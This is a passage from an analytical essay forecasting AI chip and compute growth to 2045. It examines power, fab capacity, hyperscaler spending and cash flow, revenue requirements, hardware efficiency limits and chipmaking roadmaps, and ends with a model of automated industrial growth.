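Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute, so buyers can pay a high price to get power sooner. Electricity for one gigawatt costs about $0.9 billion a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, while renting a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $10–13 billion a year in early 2026. Patel calculated that doubling the price of power would raise the hourly cost of an H100 from about $1.40 to $1.50. Data-centre builders are therefore buying ship engines, fuel cells and converted aircraft engines as well as ordinary gas turbines. Patel counted 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating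 equipment and expected about half the capacity added at the end of the decade to bypass the grid, because new grid connections can take more than five years.

These sources could plausibly supply the 2035 additions. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, China makes about 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year. Panels typically average 15–25% of their peak output, so a year's production would supply 150–250 gigawatts. That is close to the 214 gigawatts needed, though the data centres would also need batteries. The 2045 additions would take 12 to 20 times China's current annual panel output. The essay estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre running on solar power alone needs about 20,000 acres. At that density, a fleet of 9,350 gigawatts would cover an area somewhat larger than Texas, or about a third of that with densely packed panels.

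### Which limits money can relax by 2035

More spending can most easily relieve shortages of equipment that many companies make and can install within a few years, such as generators, batteries, transformers and cooling systems. Shortages of construction labour are harder to fix. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, building 214 gigawatts in a year would take nearly 900,000 workers. The United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Patel expects builders to save labour by assembling rows of servers, with their cooling and wiring, in factories in Asia, which could open well before 2035.

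Fab capacity in 2035 is much less flexible, because a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years to plan, build and bring into production, and ASML's larger expansions take about as long. Most of the chips sold in 2035 will therefore come from plants that companies approve by about 2031. A buyer who offers ten times the price in 2034 can take capacity from phones and computers, but can't create much more of it.

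By 2045 companies would have had time to build any of these things, including several generations of EUV factories, so the main limit would be whether buyers could afford the output. Cost is unlikely to stop the buildout at growth rates near 1.1×, but it becomes a serious constraint near 1.2×. Growth at 1.3× would be unaffordable unless the economy changes dramatically.

### What companies are spending now

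The four largest buyers of AI data centres spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* lists capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, as $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

This spending has outgrown the cash the companies' businesses generate. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash from running the business before investment, was growing about 23%. The two trend lines cross around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the starting date of the cash-flow fit moves the crossing to between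 roughly the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasons delays it by about a quarter.

Capital spending exceeded operating cash flow that quarter, so free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) turned negative.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Crossing that Epoch AI projected in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | –$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
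| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | –$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | –$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

Together the four companies were about $26 billion short. Oracle's free cash flow had turned negative before Epoch AI's analysis. Alphabet's first turned negative in the second quarter (Cai and Sriram, 2026, *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*), about three quarters early. Its third-quarter figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine, but it would have been negative even without the fine.

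These companies are still profitable and can borrow. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes Alphabet's plan to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta's plan to issue $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Chip companies are in effect helping to finance purchases of their own products. An August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in leading developers' compute.

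The five companies have also signed contracts for more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The total consists of $1.3 trillion in lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and the combined total includes items unrelated to data centres, such as content licences. If the companies spent all of it on AI data centres at $50 billion a gigawatt, they would get 64 gigawatts, less than the industry makes in 2031 alone in the example.

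Analysts expect far less than $3.75 trillion by then. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is that hyperscalers will spend about $1.1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Forecasts so far ahead are weak evidence, since the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Still, $1.2 trillion buys only 24 gigawatts at today's cost.

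Cash flow supports a higher figure. The four largest companies generated about $180 billion of operating cash in the third quarter, an annual rate of $720 billion. If that grew 23% a year until 2031, it would reach about $2 trillion, enough to pay for 40 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt, or all 75 if the cost fell to $27 billion. Financing the 2031 starting point would therefore be difficult, but possible with lower costs, some borrowing and spending by other buyers. SpaceX, for example, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027.

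### The revenue that would justify more

Data centre owners have to recover the $50 billion they spend on each gigawatt before the chips become obsolete. At a rent of $10–13 billion per gigawatt a year, this takes four to five years, before counting electricity and staff. AI companies must earn more than the rent. Patel estimated that Anthropic needed about $40 billion of rented compute, or four gigawatts, to serve $60 billion of new revenue. Each gigawatt that serves customers would therefore have to bring in about $15 billion a year, and more if that revenue also has to cover chips used for research.

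In an example from the Dwarkesh Podcast, AI companies would earn $324 billion a year if all 27 million of the world's software engineers paid $1,000 a month for AI agents. That would support about 22 gigawatts of chips, less than a third of the capacity made in 2031. Google and Meta's combined advertising revenue of about $400 billion would support 27 gigawatts.

On the 1.3× path, about 680 gigawatts of chips made since 2031 would be in service in 2035, and they would need to bring in roughly $10 trillion a year in revenue. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the total pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. If that total grows 3% a year, AI revenue would have to equal about 15% of it in 2035.

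| Growth in chip output | AI chips in service in 2045 | Revenue needed at $15 billion per GW | Compared with all labour pay in 2045 (about $90 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× a year | 1,190 GW | $18 trillion | 20% |
| 1.2× a year | 3,460 GW | $52 trillion | 58% |
| 1.3× a year | 9,350 GW | $140 trillion | 156% |

If a gigawatt becomes cheaper, the revenue needed falls in proportion. At $25 billion a gigawatt, the 1.2× path would need $26 trillion in revenue, which would be possible if AI did a large part of the world's office work. Even at half price, the 1.3× path would need revenue equal to more than three-quarters of all wages.

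Demand is now growing fast. According to a survey of the quarter's results by 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, cloud revenue was $46 billion at Amazon, $33 billion at Microsoft's Azure and $31 billion at Google. Their combined cloud revenue grew about 56% from a year earlier, while capital spending grew 84%. Customers have also signed contracts for years ahead, worth $561 billion at Google Cloud and $677 billion at Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest customers, so some of this future revenue depends on whether they can keep raising money and selling AI services.

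### If revenue falls short

Chip orders would fall sharply even if revenue only stopped growing. Suppose chip output grows 1.3× a year until 2035, revenue is flat after that, and chips last five years. In 2036 data-centre owners would need to replace only the 75 gigawatts of chips they bought in 2031. Their orders would fall 65%, from 214 gigawatts to 75, although customers would be using as much AI as before.

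Orders would then recover as owners replaced the larger purchases of 2032 to 2035 in turn. Production would grow 1.3× a year until 2040, but the number of chips in service would not grow, and output in 2040 would be no higher than in 2035. In practice, owners would probably run old chips for longer in a slump, which would deepen the fall in orders and smooth the recovery.

Dwarkesh Podcast sketched a milder version, in which AI investment crashes around 2029 and grows 5% a year from 2032. If the cost of a gigawatt kept falling by up to 10% a year, chip output would grow 5–17% a year. The podcast presents this scenario as an illustration, alongside an explosive one in which the world economy is growing 30% a year by 2035.

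Such a crash is a greater risk for suppliers than for companies that buy chips. A chip buyer needs demand to last three to five years, while a supplier that builds a factory for chips, turbines or transformers may need it to last 10 to 30. In the early 2000s, turbine makers expanded for a boom in electricity demand that collapsed, and the excess capacity almost bankrupted some of them. Patel says TSMC prefers to allocate scarce capacity to makers of ordinary processors, whose demand is steadier, before it gives more to AI chips.

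An idle fab loses money for years, while a chipmaker that doesn't build one gives up only potential profit, so underbuilding is the safer mistake for chipmakers, though it is expensive for everyone who needs chips. Shareholders in the companies that buy chips are now making a similar judgment. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after its October results, their largest one-day fall, while Microsoft's rose after it reported positive free cash flow and lower spending than planned. Slower growth in search advertising explains part of Alphabet's fall, and Microsoft underspent because suppliers delivered some capacity late. The credit-rating agency S&P expects six of the largest spenders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery by 2029, and lists excess capacity among the risks.

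Buyers could take over much of this risk by paying suppliers in advance. The three largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion from roughly 100 gigawatts of turbines over five years, and spend about $5 billion a year on their own plants and equipment. If buyers paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Buyers could do the same for fabs. TSMC's capital spending over the five years to 2025 was about $150 billion, less than Nvidia's revenue in 2025 alone. As long as buyers still expect AI to earn back the investment, they can afford far more chip capacity than suppliers would risk building on their own.

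### How long investors must wait for an answer

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that spending on compute would slow even without a crash. Investors don't know what AI will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns from each step before paying for the next. Larger steps also take longer. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs within days, but one that needs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth has to wait for new fabs.

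| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

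From these estimates, Edelman and Ho concluded that every tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the time before investors learn the return. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2× a year. At that pace, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

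The rule of one extra year per tenfold step accounts for less than two years of the five-year delay, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two such steps. The rest has to come from waits accumulating over successive rounds of investment, and the 2035 date is sensitive to how they add up. Edelman and Ho's main estimate was a year per tenfold step, but they thought the effect could be smaller, writing in one caveat that lead times might increase by four months per step instead of eight.

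They gave other reasons for doubt. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for a product. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects that size usually take one to two years. A government that treated AI as a wartime project could shorten the schedule further, and so could robots. The argument applies to a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if developers used more of their chips for training.

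Spending has since sped up. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure, and the largest cloud companies signed 30-year leases without waiting to see what their 2026 data centres would earn. Investors who fear falling behind evidently don't wait for returns on one investment before making the next. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

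The argument is stronger after 2035, when growth depends on new fabs instead of data centres. If investors wait 4.5 years to see the return on each round of fabs before paying for the next, annual growth of 1.3× requires each round of capacity to be 3.3 times as large as the last. Annual growth of 1.2× requires it to be 2.3 times as large, and 1.1× only 1.5 times. Memory and toolmaking companies with long experience of gluts would probably accept a 1.5-fold increase readily, but they would need buyers to guarantee the demand for a 3.3-fold increase.

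### The GATE model's case for spending far more

*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) supports the opposite conclusion, that the world should already be spending many times more. In its model, investment produces compute, compute lets AI systems do a larger share of the world's work, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses the investment that maximizes the value of the world's consumption over time. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's best choice for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, which is about 60 times what the hyperscalers actually spent.

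If AI could eventually do most of the work for which people now earn $50 trillion a year, reaching that point even a few years sooner would be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

*GATE* does take supply limits into account. A company that expands slowly pays the normal price for compute, but rapid expansion runs into shortages of fabs and tools and costs more. The model represents this with an adjustment cost:

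**total cost ÷ normal cost = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ·a·x)**

Here x is the new compute bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a is the time the industry needs to expand comfortably, and χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise. The defaults are a = 2 years, based on the time needed to build a fab, and χ = 4. For ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, the exponent is only 2.

| New compute in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost compared with the normal price |
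|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

These defaults look too steep for recent years. Buyers added more compute in 2025 than they had at the start of the year. The formula implies that this should have cost over ten times the normal price, but compute per dollar rose. The formula doesn't account for spare wafer capacity, which was plentiful in 2025, and may fit better once AI companies have used that capacity up. If so, a faster buildout would raise the price of a gigawatt, and the constant $50 billion in the 1.3× example would be too low.

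The model's optimal spending is $25 trillion even with very high penalties for speed. Epoch AI's own writers, Edelman and Ho, called this prediction dubious because the returns are so uncertain and a mistake on this scale would cost so much. Potlogea and Ho tried two additions that make investors more cautious. The first lowered the benefit that companies expect from research, since competitors often profit from it, but this hardly changed optimal spending. The second had investors assume a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. With both additions, optimal spending was still about 15% of world output.

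Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main reason for the remaining gap. They suggested that investors might expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, that automating physical work might cost more than they assumed, or that the model might have a flaw that investors can see. The default model also forecast that the world economy would grow 23% in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. They still took the results as some evidence that companies invest too little in AI.

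The planner in *GATE* also counts benefits that no company could charge for. A cloud company has to recover its investment from customers within about five years, so it will spend much less than the planner even if it agrees about what AI can do. The gap could narrow after 2035 if AI earned trillions of dollars a year and investors became confident that it would eventually do most kinds of work. Without such evidence, spending 5% of world output would be a generous assumption, and it is enough for chip output to grow about 1.1–1.2× a year.

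## How much compute each wafer will yield

Even if chip output grows only 1.1–1.2× a year, compute can grow faster as long as each wafer yields more of it. Hardware efficiency has improved about 1.35× a year, but some sources of that improvement will not last into the 2030s.

### Where the gain comes from

Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit operations has risen 36% a year. Rahman credits growing transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Lower-precision number formats and tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once) provided gains beyond the 36%.

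In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, romeo split the trend in compute per unit of silicon area into about 1.25× a year from denser transistors and 1.1× from chip designs that get more operations out of each transistor.

Nvidia's recent chips allow a rough check. Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so nearly all of the 1.25× gain in compute per unit of area between them came from design. That is 1.12× a year, close to romeo's estimate. Rubin, on a 3-nanometre process, should double Blackwell's compute per unit of area. If design contributes another 1.25×, denser transistors contribute about 1.6×. The total gain from 2022 to 2026 is then 2.5×, or about 1.26× a year. This is less than the 1.35× in Rahman's trend, probably because that trend measures whole chips, which have been getting larger.

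Chip designs still have some room to improve. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors as the multipliers need. The extra transistors store and move data and control the work, so designers can't remove them all. If designers could eventually cut the number of transistors per operation by a factor of five, improvement at 1.1× a year would use up that gain in 17 years, or around 2039.

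Lower precision offers less room for further gains. The H100 performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Developers can train models at 8 bits and sometimes at 4, so one more halving remains for most work. If the whole industry made that switch between 2035 and 2045, compute per wafer would grow by about 1.07× a year, but the switch will probably finish long before then. The H100e is also based on 8-bit operations, so a move to 4 bits would not appear in that unit.

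Faster memory and faster links between chips don't raise rated speed, but they cut the time a chip spends waiting for data. Nesov's estimates of training compute assume that chips achieve about 40% of their rated speed, so better memory and links could raise useful training compute by at most 2.5×. The possible gain for running models is probably larger. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes plans to put fast memory in the silicon layer that connects a chip to its memory stacks. That memory's bandwidth per square millimetre would rise 200-fold between about 2028 and 2041.

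| Source of gain | Recent contribution | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | about 1.25× a year | continues, but more slowly |
| Chip design | about 1.1× a year | continues until the reserve of unneeded transistors runs out |
| Lower-precision numbers | doubled the H100's speed per halving | probably used up |
| Memory and links | not part of rated speed | up to 2.5× in total for training, more for running models |

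### Area, watts and dollars

Compute per unit of area, per watt and per dollar can improve at different rates. The industry's annual compute production can't exceed any of these three products:

- **silicon area produced × compute per unit of area**
- **power available for new chips × compute per watt**
- **spending × compute per dollar**

Compute per unit of area will matter most in 2035, when fab capacity is the tightest limit, and compute per dollar will matter more by 2045, when the main limit is what buyers can afford.

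Slow progress in compute per watt could hold back compute per unit of area, even where electricity is plentiful, because a chip has to get rid of its heat. If compute per unit of area grew 1.2× a year and compute per watt only 1.1×, each square millimetre would give off about 2.4 times as much heat after ten years. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that when transistors are stacked, heat per unit of area will rise in proportion to their number and will be harder to remove.

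Buyers with a fixed budget care much less about power, since electricity is a small part of their costs. They care about the cost of a transistor, and the outlook for that is worse than for density. AMD's technology chief said in 2022 that transistors would keep improving, "but they're more expensive". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) quotes this and similar remarks. Kressel explains on the OECD's website that the difficulty of printing ever finer patterns has begun to raise the cost of each transistor.

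If that cost stayed constant, compute per dollar would improve only through chip design, at about 1.1× a year, and through any savings on margins and the rest of the data centre. The 1.49× annual gain since 2023 is a poor guide to such a period. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much rated compute per dollar as Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners directly and avoids Nvidia's margin.

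### What the industry plans for the 2030s

The most detailed public plan for successive manufacturing processes, or nodes, comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASML. Node names no longer match any physical dimension, so a better way to compare them is by the area of a standard cell, the building block of logic circuits. A common measure of that area is the cell's height multiplied by the distance between neighbouring transistor gates.

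| Node | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Under imec's plan, density rises 3.2× in 12 years, or about 1.10× a year. That doubles density about every seven years, compared with every two years in the usual statement of Moore's law. It is at the bottom of romeo's guess of 1.1–1.2× a year for density growth to 2045.

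Gates stop moving closer together after 2030, and most of the later gain comes from shorter cells. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* says today's newest transistor design can be used until the A10 process node. From A7 onwards, chipmakers could adopt the complementary FET (CFET), which stacks the two kinds of transistor that logic needs instead of placing them side by side.

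The plan may overstate the gain per wafer. For A3, imec is considering a version of CFET in which chipmakers make the two kinds of transistor on separate wafers and then bond them. Each finished wafer would hold more transistors but use two processed wafers. Even without bonding, stacking adds manufacturing steps, and each step takes time on the tools and can ruin chips. If each step ruined 1% of the remaining chips, 90% would survive ten steps and 37% would survive a hundred.

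Roadmaps also tend to slip. imec's earlier roadmap put the A2 node in 2036, with a new node every two to two and a half years. The 2026 version puts A2 around 2041, with nodes about two and a half years apart. Another logic roadmap, reported by Wccftech, has A3 in 2040 and A2 in 2043. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* found a similar five-year delay in one of the finest wiring dimensions, from 2028 to 2033. It leaves open whether chipmakers had hit a plateau or had found easier ways to raise density, such as moving power lines to the back of the chip. If A3 arrived in 2043 instead of 2038, density would grow only about 1.07× a year.

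The last steps may also need a new kind of lithography tool. ASML's technology chief said in 2022 that High-NA tools would probably be the last to increase numerical aperture. ASML has since put a successor, Hyper-NA, on its roadmap, and imec thinks chipmakers might need it for A3.

### How far conventional chips can go

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a technology that represents information as electric charge. They lose energy as heat whenever a transistor switches or a wire charges up. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that a 4-bit operation could need in such a chip:

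**energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²**

The first term is the transistors' share and the second is the wires' share. Q is the energy lost per switch, and N is both the number of transistors that switch and the number of wires that charge. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the supply voltage.

| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip | Current value |
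|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | 10^-16 joules or more |
| Transistors switched per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | – |
| Wire capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Average wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nm | about 240 nm |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | about 0.7 volts |

The range for Q starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts this limit at about 3.5 × 10^20 bit operations per joule at room temperature. A transistor that stores bits reliably needs ten to a hundred times that minimum.

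Ho and colleagues then drew many random values from these ranges. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, which they converted to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, so the energy efficiency of chips like it could improve roughly 200-fold. The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

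The industry will use up much of the 200-fold gain before 2035, which leaves less for the following decade. The next table shows the fastest average rate at which compute per watt could grow from the H100's release in 2022 until 2045 without exceeding the central estimate.

| Growth in compute per watt, 2022–2035 | Gain by 2035 | Room left | Fastest average growth, 2035–2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× a year | 18-fold | 11-fold | 1.28× a year |
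| 1.34× a year | 45-fold | 4.6-fold | 1.17× a year |
| 1.4× a year | 79-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.10× a year |

At recent growth rates of 1.34–1.4×, conventional chips would approach the central estimate of the limit around 2040. Growth of 1.34× could continue throughout the period if the true limit is five times higher, but would stop shortly before 2035 if it is five times lower.

Much of this uncertainty is about how far voltage can fall, because the energy lost in wires rises with the square of the voltage. Some studies find that chips use the least energy at 0.2 volts, which would cut wire losses about 12-fold from today's level. Others put the minimum for practical chips at 0.5 volts, which would only halve the losses.

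*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a less optimistic figure, putting the usual estimate of the CMOS floor at around 100 femtojoules per operation. The H100 uses about 700 for a 16-bit operation, so only a sevenfold gain would remain. The paper cites Ho and colleagues, among others, for the 100-femtojoule floor, but their central estimate works out at about 3.4 femtojoules. They also estimate that arithmetic alone takes about 150 femtojoules on existing chips, so 100 looks more like a near-term engineering target than a physical limit. The higher floor is still a useful warning that practical chips may stop far short of the theoretical best.

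Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't cover hardware that works on other principles. Reversible circuits recover energy instead of losing it as heat, analog circuits compute with continuous signals, and in-memory designs avoid moving data between separate memory and logic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* points out that a human cortex, running on about 20 watts, beats AI hardware drawing hundreds or thousands of watts at pattern recognition. Much better hardware is clearly possible, but we can't infer from this when anyone will be able to mass-produce it.

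*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* gives reasons to doubt that a new kind of hardware will replace CMOS. Companies have tried many alternatives for decades without displacing it. Analog signals drift with temperature and manufacturing differences, and optical components are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. The paper describes computing in memory as promising for AI and predicts that progress in chips will end in perhaps 30 years. A new kind of hardware would have to be in factories by the late 2030s to affect average growth much, so a forecaster shouldn't count on one.

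### If research spending levels off

Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thought that gains in efficiency might fall to nearly zero if spending on chips levels off. Keeping up the pace of improvement has required ever more research, which companies pay for out of chip sales, so research spending would level off too. A forecast that slows chip output but leaves efficiency growing at its old rate would omit this effect.

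Nesov replied that the 1.4× trend in price-performance was a starting point to adjust, not a confident forecast. People have always found it hard to predict what would keep Moore's law going, even while it continued. Nesov also doubted that spending would level off completely, and noted that chip research takes many years to pay off, so the results of the 2022–2030 boom have yet to arrive and could support progress in the 2030s. Still, Nesov saw little sign that extra spending had been a major factor so far.

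Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort had to grow roughly 6.5% a year for about 45 years just to keep density improving at a constant rate, so a flat research budget would slow progress.

It would probably not stop it, though. Suppose that the rate of improvement is proportional to research effort, and that each gain makes the next one harder, as Bloom and colleagues' results suggest. If research effort stops growing, the rate of improvement after t years is

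**g(t) = g₀ ÷ (1 + n × t)**

where g₀ is the rate before the change, measured logarithmically, and n is the 6.5% annual growth that research previously needed.

| Efficiency growth before research levels off | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35× a year | 1.25× | 1.20× | 1.14× |
| 1.2× a year | 1.15× | 1.12× | 1.08× |

In this model, efficiency growth fades over decades if research plateaus. A cut would be more serious. If companies halved their research after a crash, improvement would immediately fall from 1.2× to about 1.1× a year. If spending on chips instead grew 1.1× a year and companies kept putting the same share into research, research would grow faster than the historical 6.5%. The model leaves out physical limits, so it is too optimistic if chips are close to them.

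### Rising fab costs

An older version of this worry is based on Rock's law, according to which the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. The world economy takes around 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18, which began production in 2020, cost $17 billion, and world output that year was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, by about 2080 a single fab would cost as much as the world produces in a year.

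If fabs stay a constant share of the economy, their cost could double only about every 25 years, roughly six times more slowly than now. If better chips depend entirely on costlier fabs, compute per dollar would then take about 20 years to double, up from 3.5, which is growth of less than 1.04× a year.

More expensive fabs also produce far more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. This weakens the argument that rising fab costs will limit growth. How fast those costs will rise is also uncertain. If they double every four years, a fab would cost about $1.3 trillion in 2045. If they grow 13% a year, one estimate of the rate for 2001–2014, it would cost about $360 billion. Even the higher figure is under 1% of likely world output in 2045.

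Rock's law therefore doesn't rule out progress before 2045, but it makes each new node a larger financial risk. Chipmakers can't easily avoid the cost by building smaller fabs, because large plants make chips much more cheaply and some tools don't come in smaller sizes. A company that can't fill a $1 trillion fab would probably wait longer before moving to a new node. Chipmakers have already slowed from a new node every couple of years to one about every three, according to Tom's Hardware.

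### A range for 2035–2045

The table gives the growth in compute per unit of area over the decade and the conditions for each rate.

| Efficiency growth | Gain over ten years | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× a year | 2.6-fold | density grows as imec plans and design adds nothing, or each improves about 1.05× a year |
| 1.2× a year | 6.2-fold | density grows as imec plans, design keeps adding 1.1× a year, and compute per watt nearly keeps up |
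| 1.25× a year | 9.3-fold | density grows about 1.14× a year, faster than imec plans, with design adding 1.1× |
| 1.35× a year | 20-fold | density grows about 1.23× a year, or a new kind of hardware reaches mass production |

Growth in compute per wafer of 1.35× a year looks too high for this period. If heat per unit of area stays constant, sustaining that rate from 2022 to 2045 would require a nearly 1,000-fold gain in compute per watt, about five times Ho and colleagues' central limit. Growth below 1.1× a year is plausible if roadmaps slip again while a slump cuts research budgets. The most reasonable central estimate is 1.15–1.2× a year, since 1.2× already assumes that imec's schedule holds and that designers keep finding savings at their recent pace.

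## What automated chipmaking, war or agreed limits would change

The estimates of 1.1–1.2× annual growth in chip output after 2035 assume that people will still build the fabs and tools, that no war destroys the main fabs, and that governments don't cap production. If AI systems and robots did this work instead, chip output could grow faster after 2035 than it does today.

### How chips could expand their own production

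Skilled people are the one input to chipmaking that the industry can't manufacture. A company that wants more EUV mirrors needs more mirror makers, and training them takes years. AI systems that could run robots as well as a skilled person would remove this limit, because factories can make both chips and robots. Production would then expand in a loop:

1. Fabs make AI chips, and data centres run AI workers on them.
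2. The AI workers design tools and plan factories. Through robots, they also machine parts, pour concrete and repair equipment.
3. The extra labour builds more toolmaking plants, fabs, power stations and robot factories.
4. These plants make more chips and robots, so the next round starts with a larger workforce.

The speed of the loop depends on how quickly industry can make more of its own factories and machines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year without any other new technology. Binder worked from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, and considers the result in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including the one in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025)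 by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought.

For a single industry that makes everything it needs, the calculation is short:

**growth rate = (1 − a − d) ÷ b**

Here, for each dollar of output, a is the value of the materials, energy and parts used, and d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The value of the plant needed to make a dollar of output a year is b. Suppose a is 50 cents, d is 5 cents and b is 75 cents. If the remaining 45 cents all goes into new plant, the plant grows at a rate of 60% a year and output doubles in about 1.2 years.

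In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder did the same for 398 US industries at once. The three numbers become tables (matrices) A, D and B, and the task is to find the mix of industries v that lets all of them grow at the same rate g:

**(I − A − D)·v = g·B·v**

The solution with the largest g gives the fastest growth the economy can sustain. Its mix has far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy, and far fewer consumer goods.

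| How hard plants run | If all output goes back into growth | If people consume part of it |
|---|---|---|
| As in a national emergency | doubles in 1.2 years (1.8× a year) | doubles in 2.2 years (1.38× a year) |
| Every hour of the week | doubles in 9 months (2.6× a year) | doubles in 1.2 years (1.77× a year) |

Even the slowest of these rates is above 1.3×. Binder assumed that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it can work around the clock. A server with eight H100-class chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The estimate of 130 workers is based on a central estimate of the human brain's computing power, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. The result is not very sensitive to the costs of robots and servers. If both were ten times higher, the economy would still double in just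 over two years at today's operating hours.

Faster growth of this kind would also loosen the limits set by money and electricity. Chip output growing 1.3× a year looked unaffordable because the rest of the economy grew only 3% a year. In an automated economy, power stations, data centres and chip output would all expand together, and spending on chips could stay a constant share of the economy.

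Growth would take some years to reach these rates because today's economy has too few machine tools and almost no capable robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years (1.19× a year), then doubles again in two.

### Whether fabs would hold the loop back

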